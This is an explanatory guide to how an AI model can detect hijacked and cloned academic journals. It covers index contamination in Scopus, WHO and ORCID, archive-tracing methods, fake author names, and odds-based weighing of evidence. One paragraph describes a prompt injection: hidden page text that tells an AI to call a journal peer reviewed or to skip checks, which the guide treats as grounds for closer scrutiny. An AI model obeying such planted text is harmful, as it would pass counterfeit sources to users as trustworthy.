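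An assistant with access to Scopus can look for a jump in a journal's yearly output, though a jump alone doesn't prove a hijacking, because bought-out journals also expand quickly. The language and numbering of the articles can also help identify a counterfeit. The genuine Hong Kong Journal of Social Sciences published only in Chinese and, according to one Chinese website, closed in 2022 with volume 58. Retraction Watch reports that Scopus nevertheless contained probably more than 55 papers from a counterfeit, including English papers from a supposed issue 59.

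### Elsevier's response

In 2021, Abalkina gave Elsevier, which owns Scopus, evidence about several of these journals. In September 2023 she found that their illicit papers or links were still in Scopus, and that 41 of the 67 hijacked journals were still affecting the index. When her study appeared that November, Elsevier told Science that it had started a thorough investigation and had already removed 13 homepage links. In December it deleted the homepage links of every journal in Scopus. By May 2024 only nine of the hijacked journals remained, according to Abalkina's slides for a conference talk on the study.

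Deleting the homepage links stopped Scopus from sending authors to counterfeit sites, but it did not keep counterfeit papers out of the database. The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024) reports Abalkina's warning that this might not be enough. Later that year, she wrote on Retraction Watch that hijacked journals remained in Scopus and that new ones were still getting in.

Scopus has also readmitted hijackers after removing their papers. After the translation journal Linguistica Antverpiensia extended its title and moved to a new domain, hijackers registered the old domain in 2021 and revived the shorter title. Isabelle Robert, the genuine journal's chief editor, told Science that Scopus was slow to make corrections and later indexed more papers from the hijackers. An Elsevier employee discussed an earlier case, involving the Transylvanian Review, in the comments on Retraction Watch's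 *How did content from a hijacked journal end up* (2020). The employee acknowledged that removal had taken "more time than desired" but argued that such cases need deep investigation before anyone acts.

When Scopus removes papers, it doesn't document the deletions, which Abalkina criticises as a lack of transparency. An assistant that finds no record of an article can't tell whether Scopus deleted it or never indexed it, so a user who remembers seeing it there may be right. The assistant should give the date of its search and avoid saying that Scopus never listed the article.

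Thomas Jefferson University's *Scopus Addresses Hijacked Journal Sites* advises authors to reach a journal through the "view at publisher" links on individual articles, which use DOIs, now that Scopus no longer shows homepage links. This method fails if a hijacker registered the DOI or if the DOI's record is out of date. To make it safer, we propose choosing an article from well before the suspected hijacking and then confirming the journal's address in a source outside Scopus.

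### Web of Science and Google Scholar

Abalkina studied Scopus because anecdotal reports suggested that it contained more hijacked journals than Web of Science or Dimensions, another large publication database. Her slides mention only "individual cases" in Web of Science. The known cases include papers from the hijacked Russian Law Journal. In May 2023, Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates paper mills, found another case. Abalkina reports that a fraudulent publisher had registered the expired domain of the journal Lampyrid, and that Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, still linked to that domain in its Master Journal List. An assistant therefore shouldn't rely on the list's links to confirm a journal's address.

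Web of Science may be better protected than Scopus. A former manager of publisher relations for the Web of Science editorial team commented on Abalkina's post about the Romanian journal, writing that the team's editors research possible hijackings and often contact the legitimate publishers. The commenter thought Scopus relied less on people to choose content. This is a former employee's opinion, though it fits the anecdotal reports. Without a search of Web of Science like Abalkina's search of Scopus, the difference in known cases could partly reflect where people have looked.

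Google Scholar offers much less assurance, because it collects papers from the web automatically and has no editors who select journals. It indexes hijacked journals, and Abalkina advises researchers to use it carefully for literature searches. A Google Scholar record can help an assistant find the page that hosts an article, but it is not evidence that the journal is genuine. A record without a link may only be a ghost reference.

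Abalkina's slides list "DOI fraud" as the way hijackers get into Dimensions, so an assistant that has already checked an article's DOI may learn nothing more from finding the article there.

### Databases that copy other databases

Once a paper is in Scopus, other databases may import it. Abalkina traced unauthorised papers from Scopus into ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher an identifier and a list of publications, and into the World Health Organization's database of research on COVID-19.

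Abalkina found 383 papers from hijacked journals in the WHO database, which then contained about 320,000 papers drawn from sources such as Medline, Scopus and Web of Science. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *COVID-19 studies in “hijacked” journals*, the 383 papers came from counterfeits of Linguistica Antverpiensia, the Turkish Journal of Computer and Mathematics Education and the Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology. Abalkina sent the list to the WHO, which began to re-evaluate the database's contents.

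That is only about one paper in 800, but an assistant answering a medical question might well give extra weight to a paper from a WHO collection. Research on a virus is also out of place in a translation journal, but the import process evidently didn't filter it out. An assistant that finds a paper in both Scopus and the WHO database should count the two records as one piece of evidence unless it knows the WHO got the paper from another source.

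### Citations in reputable journals

An assistant may also treat citations in good journals as a sign that an article is reliable. Abalkina and colleagues tested how safe this is in the 2022 citation study described earlier. They call an article "citejacked" if it cites a paper from a hijacked journal.

All 12 hijacked journals in the study had entered international databases. The researchers searched the full text of articles in Dimensions for the journals' titles. They kept only articles in journals on the Norwegian register, to exclude preprints and predatory journals. The 828 citejacked articles made up 58.3% of the results.

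The 828 articles came from 67 publishers, including some of the largest. Articles in PLoS One and Springer Nature's Journal of Supercomputing, for example, cited papers from the false Romanian journal. Peer reviewers at these journals evidently missed the bad references, so a citation in a reputable journal doesn't show that anyone checked where the cited paper came from.

The other 593 articles mentioned the genuine journal or used the same words for something else, so an assistant that flagged every article containing one of the 12 titles would have been wrong about 42% of the time. This is the best available measure of how badly title matching can perform, although the rate would vary by journal. A famous journal with one obscure counterfeit would produce far more false alarms.

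Extrapolating the count to all hijacked journals would probably overestimate the total, because papers in international databases are easier to find and cite than those on an obscure website. Once a paper is in a database, each citation makes it look more credible to the next reader. An assistant that ranks papers by citation count adds to this effect when it recommends the paper.

Abalkina and colleagues suggest that references to hijacked journals may help to identify problematic articles, since papers in these journals can involve plagiarism, citation cartels (groups that agree to cite one another) or paper mills. An assistant could use such a reference as a reason to examine the citing article more closely, but it shouldn't reject the article for it, because an honest researcher can cite a hijacked journal by mistake.

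### What each kind of record can support

In 2021, a paper from the false Romanian journal could have had a Scopus record, a WHO record, an entry in its author's ORCID list and a citation in PLoS One. All four could have come from one counterfeit site. An assistant should therefore check how each record was created before treating it as confirmation. The table lists proposed limits on what an assistant may conclude.

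| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact address in the Checker | Abalkina judged the site to be a hijacked journal | Whether older articles at a captured domain are genuine |
| Title or ISSN in the Checker | Someone has impersonated the journal | Which version published the article |
| Nothing in the Checker | Very little, especially for a new site | Whether the site is genuine |
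| Journal profile in Scopus or Web of Science | The index covers a journal with that title and ISSN | Whether the suspect site belongs to that journal |
| Article record in Scopus or Web of Science | The index accepted the article under the journal's name | Whether the genuine journal reviewed and published it |
| Google Scholar record | A page or a reference exists | Almost everything about the journal |
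| WHO or ORCID record | The paper has reached another database | Whether anyone checked it independently |
| Citation in a reputable journal | Another author used the paper | Whether that author noticed where it was published |

Scopus and Web of Science are still useful for checking details of the genuine journal, such as its usual subjects, yearly output and years of coverage, which an assistant can compare with the suspect site. The assistant can also check whether the index has the other articles from the same issue as the one in question. If Scopus lists every article in a genuine issue except that one, the hijackers may have inserted it into a copied contents list, although a gap in indexing could also explain this. The genuine journal's own contents list usually shows whether the article belongs to the issue.

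## Examining a journal's archive, articles and authors

Registers and lists often don't settle whether a site is genuine, especially if it is new. An assistant can then examine what the journal has published. A hijacker has to supply back issues for a journal it never ran, and it fills new issues with whatever authors will pay to publish. Both practices leave signs, but many of the same signs appear in legitimate journals.

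### The Journal of Research on the Lepidoptera

Sometimes the reference alone is enough to show that a paper came from a hijacked journal. The Journal of Research on the Lepidoptera, the butterfly journal discussed earlier, published 49 volumes between 1962 and 2017. Its impostor published 262 papers as volumes 50 and 51 from 2018 to 2022. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's list of these papers includes "Smoking and Dental Caries", from volume 51 (2020), pages 655 to 659.

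An assistant that has the journal's closing date can reject this reference without opening the article. The last genuine volume was 49, and the journal had been closed for three years by 2020. The article is about tooth decay, but the journal covered butterflies and moths. The page numbers are also odd, because the impostor's volume 51 ran to at least page 1,150, whereas the farewell editorial in volume 49 is on page 91.

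A paper's subject is the least reliable of these clues. One of the impostor's few on-topic papers was about the sweet potato hornworm, a moth, in Iraq. An assistant that checked only the subject would accept it, but the paper's volume and date still show that it came from the impostor.

The assistant should look up the last genuine volume, not calculate it. This journal's volume 49 appeared in 2017, but it would have appeared in 2010 if the journal had published one volume a year, as many do.

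These checks are easy, yet the fraud lasted for years. Crossref revoked the impostor's membership in April 2021, but only for unpaid fees. Another nine months passed before anyone noticed that the impostor was publishing papers on basketball and Hemingway under the name of a closed butterfly journal.

If the genuine journal is still publishing, volume numbers and dates are much less useful, because a hijacker can copy the current numbering. The assistant then needs the genuine contents list or, if there isn't one online, evidence from other hijacked journals.

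### How one clone leads to others

Authors expect an established journal to have back issues, and a site that opened last month has none. Abalkina explains that hijackers therefore fill their archives with articles copied from other hijacked journals or generated by AI. Someone who runs several counterfeits can save work by using the same articles in all of them. Her archive method exploits this:

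1. Start with a site already known to be a hijacked journal.
2. Collect the titles of papers in its back issues.
3. Search the web for those titles, and note any other journal that displays the same papers.
4. Check whether that journal is hijacked too, by examining its ISSN, domain registration and editorial board.
5. Search for the titles in its archive, and repeat the process with each new site.

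Abalkina examined journal archives in her 2021 paper to find 62 web addresses of 57 hijacked journals, and she predicted two clones before they began operating. Shared page templates can provide further leads.

Links between sites can also reveal a network. In *Identifying undetected hijacked journals in medical science*, Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2026) followed the outbound links from six known hijacked medical journals and found four more suspects. However, a link does not prove that two sites belong to the same network. Orduña-Malea notes that counterfeits often link to the genuine journal to look credible, and that intruders plant links to fraudulent sites on university websites they have broken into.

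An assistant usually starts with a suspect site instead of a known clone, so we propose running the archive method in reverse. The assistant would pick about five distinctive titles from the suspect's older issues and search for each in quotation marks. If the same papers appear in a journal listed on the Checker, the suspect probably belongs to the same network. One shared paper is much weaker evidence than five, because the suspect may be a genuine journal whose article a hijacker copied.

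A journal that isn't hijacked can also share a paper with a hijacked one because the authors published it in both. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* reports 15 papers that appeared first in hijacked journals and later in other journals.

The method works best when the same people run several sites. It would miss a counterfeit with a newly generated archive, which is now easy to produce. It would also be little help to an assistant checking a site like the counterfeit of Müller's journal, where most of the archive was copied from the genuine journal.

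### Signs that honest journals share

The other common warning signs have plausible explanations in the hijackers' business, but each also occurs in a sound journal.

| Sign | Why hijacked journals show it | A sound journal with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Papers outside the subject in the title | Every accepted paper brings in a fee | Philosophical Magazine publishes physics |
| A jump in output | Hijackers sell as many papers as they can | PLOS ONE grew from about 1,200 articles in 2007 to more than 31,000 in 2013 |
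| Acceptance within days | Nobody reviews the papers | Eurosurveillance accepted a paper on a coronavirus test in a day in January 2020 |
| A missing or locked archive | The older papers may not exist | The Lancet keeps many articles behind a paywall |
| Very low fees | Many customers have little money | The Journal of Machine Learning Research charges authors nothing |
| An impact factor that can't be confirmed | A high number attracts authors | eLife lost its impact factor in 2025, so older pages quote one that is missing from the current list |
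| An editorial board that also appears elsewhere | Copying names costs nothing | Transactions and Memoirs of the American Mathematical Society share a board |

The evidence on subject matter is mixed. *Unveiling the Hidden Menace* found that hijacked medical journals mostly kept to medicine, but it covered only ten of the 21 counterfeit sites it set out to study, because nine were unavailable and two required a subscription. Half of its 3,384 papers came from just two sites. The researchers also analysed the papers together and checked only whether the topics were medical, so a counterfeit ear, nose and throat journal full of diabetes papers would have passed. An assistant should therefore compare an article with the journal's specialty, as shown by its genuine older issues, and not just with its broad field.

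Even nonsense papers don't prove that a journal is hijacked. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* describes two genuine journals with impact factors that each published at least 400 bad papers. One was Elsevier's Microprocessors and Microsystems, where editors had been taking less and less time to assess papers. The other was Springer's Arabian Journal of Geosciences, whose problem papers the researchers call "absurd". An assistant should distrust those articles without concluding that either journal was hijacked.

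Publication dates can mislead in both directions. Very quick acceptance suggests that nobody reviewed a paper, but Orduña-Malea warns that editors sometimes alter the dates for reasons unrelated to quality. A hijacker can also print a submission date several months before the real one.

A locked archive is suspicious mainly when its articles can't be found anywhere else. According to *Unveiling the Hidden Menace*, some hijackers fill old issues with invented or plagiarised titles and abstracts but no full papers. The Lancet also has paywalled articles, but they appear in library catalogues, in PubMed and in the reference lists of other papers. We propose that the assistant choose a few locked articles from different years and search for them in such places. Finding nothing is weaker evidence against a small regional journal than against a supposedly famous one, because a small journal's articles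 may be listed in few places.

Hijackers' prices vary widely, so fees are most informative when the assistant knows what the real journal charges. Orduña-Malea describes a case in which the editors of International Development Planning Review began receiving messages about publication fees, although their journal doesn't charge any. An assistant that found both websites could notice that only one of them asks for a fee.

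An unconfirmed impact factor is weak evidence of hijacking. According to a headline in Retraction Watch's weekly roundup for 5 December 2026, 20,000 journals boast dubious "impact factors", about 50 times the number of entries on the Checker. A careful counterfeiter can also copy the genuine journal's figure.

Editorial boards are also weak evidence that a site is genuine, because a clone can copy the real journal's board name for name. A mismatch is more useful. If the site names an editor-in-chief whose university page mentions a different journal, or no editorial work at all, the assistant has reason to look further.

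### Plagiarism and paper mills

Copied text is common in hijacked journals. In *Prevalence of plagiarism in hijacked journals*, Abalkina (2025) examined 936 papers from 58 hijacked journals whose archives were free to read in June 2021. She ran the papers through the text-matching program Urkund and checked the results by hand. She found plagiarism in 618 papers (66%), and in 259 (28%) at least a quarter of the text matched other sources.

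An assistant can't use these figures to judge how strongly plagiarism suggests that a journal is hijacked, because the study has no matching sample from genuine journals. Genuine journals also publish plagiarised work. *Publication and collaboration anomalies* reports that a commission of the Russian Academy of Sciences investigated 2,528 papers with plagiarism or obscure authorship in 541 Russian journals, and that the journals retracted more than 800 of the papers. A journal without plagiarism may still be hijacked, since Abalkina found none in about a third of her sample. Her sample also left out journals with locked archives, where copying is harder to detect.

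If an assistant finds that an article is copied, it can look for the original. We propose searching for two or three unusual sentences from the middle of the article. An older match in another journal may be the source and may have gone through peer review there.

Papers from paper mills have weaker links to hijacked journals. International Publisher LLC, a Russian mill, sold places in author lists for €180 to €5,000, with first place costing the most. *Publication and collaboration anomalies* compared 1,009 of the mill's advertisements with published papers by title, year, number of authors and the journal's country, and found at least 434 probable matches. Those papers appeared in both predatory and reputable journals. Only 22 of the mill's papers have been traced to hijacked journals.

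A paper's author list can look strange. A Russian journalist bought a place on a paper based on a survey of students in Omsk. None of its authors lived or worked in the region, and none specialised in education. They included journalists, a chemist, a historian and an engineer. An assistant could notice such a combination, but honest interdisciplinary teams can look similar. The paper appeared in the Journal of Entrepreneurship Education, and its author list raised doubts about who wrote it, not about whether the journal was hijacked.

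### Real names on false papers

A famous author's name doesn't show that an obscure journal is legitimate, because a fraudster can copy a name as easily as an ISSN. On 9 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *‘AI slop’ papers published under prominent academics’ names* exposed three journals that copied names this way. Inside Higher Ed reprinted the article four days later under almost the same title.

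In the reprint, Asaf (2026) reports that Alan Said found a paper under his name in the American International Journal of Research and Innovation. He complained to the company that had registered the journal's domain, and the company told him the article was gone. It was still online, but under another person's name. Two days later, it appeared under a third name.

Said also found two sister journals with similar graphics and the same editor-in-chief and board. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Michael I. Jordan and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. All three journals' domains dated from 2026, but their archives displayed papers from several years earlier. The third journal charged $80 for a paper with up to four authors and only $10 for one with five or more.

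These are invented journals, but hijackers use the same trick. The counterfeit of Müller's journal, for example, put earlier contributors' names on fabricated articles.

People named as authors or editors often don't know they have been listed. *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec, who learned of a paper falsely attributed to him from the reporter's email. Kanakaraju Manupati, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, was surprised to find himself on the editorial board. An assistant therefore can't assume that a paper is genuine because the well-known scholar named on it hasn't complained.

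Manning had already seen two other false papers under his name, in journals outside the three that Times Higher Education investigated. One journal had a title very similar to that of the respected International Journal of Computer Vision. The other covered clinical medicine, an unlikely subject for a researcher who works on language.

In the same account, Spinellis describes downloading the whole website of the Global International Journal of Innovative Research, which had published a false article under his name. He examined the 53 articles with the fewest citations, and at least 48 appeared to be AI-generated. He had picked a suspicious group, so this isn't the rate for the whole journal. The false article gained three citations within months.

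### Authors who do not exist

Other papers list authors that a language model seems to have made up. When asked to invent an expert, models tend to produce the same few names, some of which tend to appear together. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on a preprint by researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about two of these names, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen.

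The researchers searched for such names on Zenodo, an open repository, and found 1,655 records listed as published in nonexistent journals, with false dates. The records had real DOIs, because anyone with a free Zenodo account can create one. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar had indexed papers by these "ghost" authors. Some of these authors had profiles on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, with collaborators who were also fictitious.

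An assistant shouldn't reject a paper just because its author is called Marcus Chen, since real people have that name. The dates are a better clue, because many of the ghost papers claimed to be older than their Zenodo uploads. Honest researchers also upload old papers, but then the assistant should be able to find the original publication in a real journal.

### Confirming who wrote an article

We propose the following check when an article's credibility depends partly on its author, or when an eminent name appears in an obscure journal:

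1. Find the author's page through their university's website, without following links from the article.
2. Compare the affiliation, email address and research field with those on the article.
3. Look for the exact title in the author's own list of publications.
4. Look for it in the author's ORCID record, and see who added the entry.
5. If the article is missing, check whether the lists include the author's other papers from the same period.

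The fourth step matters because researchers don't add all of their ORCID entries themselves. Each entry shows its source, and unauthorised papers have reached ORCID from Scopus. An entry the author added is much better evidence than one added automatically. A Google Scholar profile is a poor substitute, since the false papers under Said's and Vasant Dhar's names reached them through Google Scholar.

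Many researchers rarely update their web pages, so an article missing from one often means nothing. It means more if the author has listed every other paper from that year. Even then, the assistant should report that it could not confirm authorship and suggest that the user write to the author at the address on the university's website.

Confirming that a researcher wrote an article doesn't show that the journal is genuine, because an honest researcher who paid a hijacker may list the article on their own page. This check can expose the use of a researcher's name without permission, but most papers by the hijackers' real customers will pass it.

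### Automatic detection

Researchers have tried to automate some of these judgements, for example with decision trees. A decision tree classifies a website through a series of tests on its features, where each result determines the next test. *Presenting An Approach For Recognizing The Detecting Hijacked Journals* trained one on 104 records of genuine and hijacked journals. Its abstract gives the error rate as 9% in one place and 1% in another, with no explanation.

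Even the better-looking of these figures would need a much larger test to confirm them. The final test of an earlier decision tree, also based on 104 journals, used only five genuine and five hijacked journals. If a classifier got all five genuine journals right, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

An error rate of 9% would also produce many false warnings in ordinary use, because most journals an assistant comes across are not hijacked. Suppose 10 sites in every 1,000 are hijacked and the classifier is wrong 9% of the time on both hijacked and genuine sites. It would catch about nine of the 10 hijacked sites but wrongly flag about 89 of the 990 genuine ones, so only about one warning in 11 would be correct.

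Detectors for predatory journals have had larger training sets and high scores. Šamárek and Martinek review two of them. Ateeq and Al-Khalifa trained seven models on 9,866 journals, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of predatory journals caught, and has a maximum of 1. Chen and colleagues used the text of journal websites, with 833 links to predatory journals and 1,213 to legitimate ones, and reported an F1 score of 0.98.

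Teixeira da Silva and colleagues then tried Chen's tool on the 50 journals that the Financial Times uses to rank business schools. It labelled 44 of them (88%) as suspected predatory, probably because many of its legitimate examples came from the Directory of Open Access Journals, while most of the Financial Times journals are subscription titles whose websites use different language. The tool had learned to separate two lists of journals rather than to recognise fraud.

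Such a detector is even less suited to cloned sites. If a hijacker copies the genuine journal's pages word for word, a classifier that uses only the text should give both sites the same score. To tell them apart, it would need information from outside the page, such as the domain's history or its links to other counterfeits.

Šamárek and Martinek propose a similar approach for illegitimate journals in general. They would build a graph of the connections between authors, articles, journals and publishers, and search it for unusual clusters. They argue that publishing fraud is organised in networks, which a program can't detect by judging one journal at a time. Abalkina's archive searches and the link analysis by Hegedűs and colleagues already follow such connections on a small scale. An assistant couldn't build such a graph while answering a user's question, but it could query one that somebody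 else maintained.

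## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to cite

Running every check described so far could take an assistant an hour per citation, and the journal would usually turn out to be genuine. The assistant therefore needs an order for the checks, a way to combine inconclusive results, and a rule for what to do with the citation. The order, verdicts and sample wordings below are proposals.

### Which checks to run, and when to stop

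When Retraction Watch asked Abalkina how to verify a suspect journal, she listed the domain's registration data first, then the DOIs and the subjects of the papers, and finally the Hijacked Journal Checker. Software should start with the Checker, because looking up a domain in a stored copy is almost instant and a match usually settles the question. Some universities already run this kind of check on every page a reader opens. Tilburg University's *Hijacked journal alerts in Lean Library Access extension* describes a browser extension that warns users when they visit a site the university considers hijacked.

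| Stage | When to run it | Checks | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every citation | Exact domain in the Checker; DOI and its registration record; domain against an address from an independent source | All three agree, or the domain is in the Checker |
| 2 | After a warning sign, or when the claim carries weight | The genuine journal's contents list; news of a sale or move; warnings from the genuine editors | One of these settles the question |
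| 3 | If doubt remains and no other source supports the claim | Archived copies and registration date; shared back issues; the author's own publication list | No remaining check could change what the assistant does |

The first stage is fast enough to run on every citation. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) ran an open-source tool over 113 million bibliography entries from arXiv papers in about nine and a half days, or nearly 140 a second. The tool used 22 lists and databases, all stored locally. An assistant that has to query websites will be much slower, but it rarely has more than a few dozen citations to check.

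When a search returns many papers, the assistant should check each journal once rather than once per paper. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026), which introduces the same tool, gives the example of a systematic review whose first search returns 847 papers from 312 journals, so checking by journal would save more than half the checks. Because journals can be hijacked, the assistant should store each result under the web domain as well as the title. If it stored only the title, a favourable result for the genuine Seybold Report would also clear its five counterfeits. The assistant should also store the date of the check, because a domain can change owners afterwards.

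A claim is important if relying on it could harm the user or if the answer depends on it. Examples include a drug dose and a statistic with only one source. The assistant should run the second stage of checks on these claims even when nothing looks wrong, because a recently hijacked domain can pass every check in the first stage.

The contents list comes first in the second stage because it shows whether the genuine journal published this particular article, while most other checks assess the website. On a site like the counterfeit of Müller's journal, checking it would distinguish the copied articles from the invented ones.

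Replacing the source often takes less work than finishing the investigation. If an established journal has published the same finding, the assistant can cite that paper instead and stop investigating.

### Decisive evidence and suggestive signs

Any one of these three findings should be enough to call a site hijacked:

- The exact domain is in the Checker, the entry expresses no doubt, and the article dates from the hijackers' time at that address.
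- The genuine editors or publisher name the site as false, on a page whose address the assistant has confirmed independently.
- The site uses the ISSN, publisher or editors of a journal that has its real home elsewhere, and the real journal's full contents list for that issue doesn't include the article.

An article is genuine if it appears in a contents list that the journal's real publisher controls, even if the assistant first found the article on a cloned site.

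A new domain, an unfamiliar publisher or an off-topic paper is only suggestive evidence that a journal has been hijacked or cloned. A matching ISSN is weaker still, and is almost no evidence that a site is genuine. Florath compared the ISSNs in 455 entries from the Checker and found that the clone used exactly the real journal's number in 370, the numbers overlapped in another 65, and only six clones had a different one.

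That a journal's site is still online is weak evidence that it is genuine. Abalkina told Elsevier about the counterfeit Journal of Informetrics, but the site was still running when she spoke to Retraction Watch, and she noted that some domain registrars won't act without a court decision. According to Orduña-Malea, many editorial teams have asked Google and Google Scholar to remove or demote counterfeit sites and received no reply.

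A genuine journal can share its title with one on a list of predatory journals. Algeria's research directorate publishes such a list, which includes a Journal of Scientific Computing at jscglobal.org. That journal appears to have been a clone with its own ISSN. Florath found 1,719 references that matched this entry and no other predatory list. Software that relied on the title alone would have rejected all of them, even though their ISSNs and DOIs showed that they cited the genuine journal, which Springer Nature publishes.

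Counting only unfavourable results doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the evidence in a journal's favour. The tool labelled 2,197 references predatory under its standard rule, which weighs the evidence for and against a journal. When Florath instead counted every reference with at least two votes against its journal, the total rose to 13,396.

### Claims and instructions on the page

An assistant should never count a website's description of itself as evidence that the site is genuine, because whoever built the site could have written anything there. *Predatory Journals*, a January 2025 editorial by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, warns that predatory journals may falsely claim to follow the committee's recommendations or to belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics. They may also invent their indexing and citation figures.

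The assistant can still use these claims as leads. If a site says it is listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals, the assistant can check the directory. A listing with the same web address is evidence because the directory's staff wrote it. If there is no listing, the false claim counts against the site, although a journal that recently left the directory may have an outdated page.

The same rule covers text addressed to AI systems. A page could include an instruction, perhaps invisible to human readers, to describe the journal as peer reviewed or to skip further checks. The assistant should ignore it and continue, but an attempt to influence the verdict is also a reason to move to the second stage. Notices about copyright or automated downloading don't justify that step, since honest publishers post them too.

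### Combining signs with odds

Many suspect sites show several suggestive signs and nothing decisive. One way to combine the signs is to work in odds. A probability of 1 in 500 is the same as odds of 1 to 499, or one hijacked site for every 499 genuine ones. Each new sign multiplies the odds by a factor:

factor = share of hijacked sites with the sign ÷ share of genuine sites with the sign

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1 in 500 of the journal sites an assistant retrieves is a clone. The assistant finds that the publisher in the DOI record differs from the one in the ISSN Portal. If 80% of clones and 4% of genuine sites show this mismatch, it is 20 times as likely on a clone as on a genuine site. The assistant then finds that the site's web address is new. If 60% of clones and 2% of genuine sites have new addresses, a new address is 30 times as likely on a clone.

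If the two signs are independent, the assistant can multiply both factors:

1/499 × 20 × 30 = 1.2

Odds of 1.2 to 1 are a probability of about 55%, so the site is more likely to be a clone than not.

However, the signs are probably not independent. When a publisher lawfully sells a journal, the buyer may move it to a new address before every register has recorded the sale. One event then causes both signs. Suppose that, because of such sales, 0.8% of genuine sites show both signs, instead of the 0.08% that independence would imply. Among clones the figure is still 48%, so the joint factor is 48 ÷ 0.8 = 60, and the calculation becomes:

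1/499 × 60 = 0.12

That is a probability of about 11%. The table shows the same calculation as counts for 50,000 sites, of which 100 are clones.

| Sign | Clones | Genuine sites | Chance that a site with the sign is a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher mismatch | 80 | 1,996 | 4% |
| New web address | 60 | 998 | 6% |
| Both, if independent | 48 | 40 | 55% |
| Both, if lawful sales often cause both | 48 | 399 | 11% |

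Before multiplying two factors, an assistant should check whether one innocent event could explain both signs. If it overlooked such a common cause, it would suspect the site far too strongly.

The probability estimate also helps the assistant choose the next check. Suppose it looks for another weak sign, such as an off-topic paper, which 60% of clones and 20% of genuine sites would show. Finding one would raise the probability that the site is a clone from 11% to 27%, and not finding one would lower it to 6%, so neither result would justify a verdict.

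If the assistant looks up the transfer instead, the old publisher is a better source than Crossref, because the publisher knows whether it gave up the journal. The table's inputs are again illustrative.

| What the old publisher's website shows | Share of clones | Share of genuine sites with both signs | Chance of a clone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The journal has moved to this address | 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
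| Nothing about a move | 39% | 19% | 20% |
| The journal is still published at the old address | 60% | 1% | 88% |

With these inputs, the transfer lookup would give a fairly clear answer for about 350 of the 447 sites that show both signs. The search for an off-topic paper would not give a clear answer for any of them. The lookup is more useful because it tests the innocent explanation, which an off-topic paper cannot rule out. Even at 88%, the assistant should check the contents list before calling the site hijacked, since the old publisher's page may be out of date.

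The starting probability matters as much as the signs. Florath matched 573 of 8.7 million cited references to a list of hijacked titles, or about 1 in 15,000, and some of those references were probably to the genuine journals. With that starting probability, the joint factor of 60 gives only 0.4%. But the references came from arXiv papers, more than half of them in computer science, and the list surely misses some counterfeits. For an obscure print journal that already has several known clones, an assistant might start from 1 in 20, and the same two signs would then raise the probability to 76%.

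The odds depend heavily on guesses, so the assistant should use them to decide what to check next. It should not give users the resulting percentage, because "an 11% chance of hijacking" would sound like a measurement.

### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Basis | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Independent sources confirm the address and nothing remains unexplained, or the real journal's contents list includes the article | Cite it |
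| Hijacked | At least one decisive finding | Cite the genuine article or the plagiarised original if there is one; otherwise drop the source |
| Unresolved | Anything else | Cite it with the doubt stated, or use a better source |

"Genuine" refers only to the journal's identity, so predatory journals can be genuine, and so can a bought-out journal that needs a warning with a date. Florath similarly says that the journal-checking tool assesses whether a journal is legitimate, not whether its research is good. In The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, Jennifer Byrne, who studies fraudulent research, says that good and bad papers can appear in both questionable and good journals. She worries more about problem journals that look respectable.

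If the assistant concludes that a journal is hijacked, it should first search the genuine journal for the article's exact title, because the counterfeit may have copied a real paper. If that fails, it can look for an original that the article plagiarised. In either case, it must read the article it finds before citing it, because a plagiarist may have changed the numbers in the copy.

The authors may also have published the work again elsewhere. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* reports that the text of republished papers differed slightly from the original, so a claim from the first version may be missing from the second. Those papers came from a paper mill, so the second journal's acceptance is not much reassurance. A preprint or thesis by an honest author would be a better source.

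If none of these searches succeeds, the assistant should look for independent support for the claim. If it finds none, it should leave the claim out or tell the user that the only source is an unreviewed paper. An article about hijacked journals may need to cite one as an example. The citation should then give the false site's address and identify the site as a counterfeit.

An unresolved source can illustrate a point or add to other evidence, but it shouldn't be the only support for an important claim. The right action also depends on what the user plans to do. A user who is only reading a paper can tolerate some doubt about the journal, but one who is about to pay it $500 should wait. ICMJE suggests that researchers forward a suspicious invitation to the legitimate journal and ask whether the journal sent it, which also alerts the editors to the imitation.

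### When a sound paper cites a hijacked one

When a respectable paper cites one from a hijacked journal, as in the 828 cases that Abalkina and colleagues found, the assistant should find the sentence containing the citation and work out which of the paper's claims depend on it.

Often nothing in a paper depends on the hijacked article it cites. Florath cites research by Taşkın and colleagues, who classified 9,995 sentences that cited articles in predatory journals and found that 97.3% were neutral towards the cited work. A paper can still take an important number from an article it cites neutrally, but many citations only note that somebody has studied the subject. If the paper reports its own experiment and mentions the hijacked article in its introduction, the citation doesn't affect its results.

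The problem is more serious when the paper takes data or a method from the hijacked article. Suppose a review averages the results of 12 clinical trials, and one trial comes from a hijacked journal. The assistant should look for an analysis that leaves that trial out. If the review doesn't have one but gives each trial's result and weight, the assistant may be able to recalculate the average without it. Otherwise, it should tell the user that the average includes an unreviewed trial and that the effect of removing it is unknown.

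If a paper in a respectable journal repeats a figure from a hijacked article, an assistant should not cite only the respectable paper, because that would make the figure look peer reviewed. The assistant should trace the figure to its original source and judge it by that source.

### Missing peer review is not a false claim

If a journal is judged to be hijacked, the assistant can no longer count approval by independent experts as a reason to believe its articles. The findings may still be correct, since even a plagiarised article may repeat a correct result from the paper it copied. The assistant should therefore say that nobody is known to have reviewed the article, and assess the claim from other evidence.

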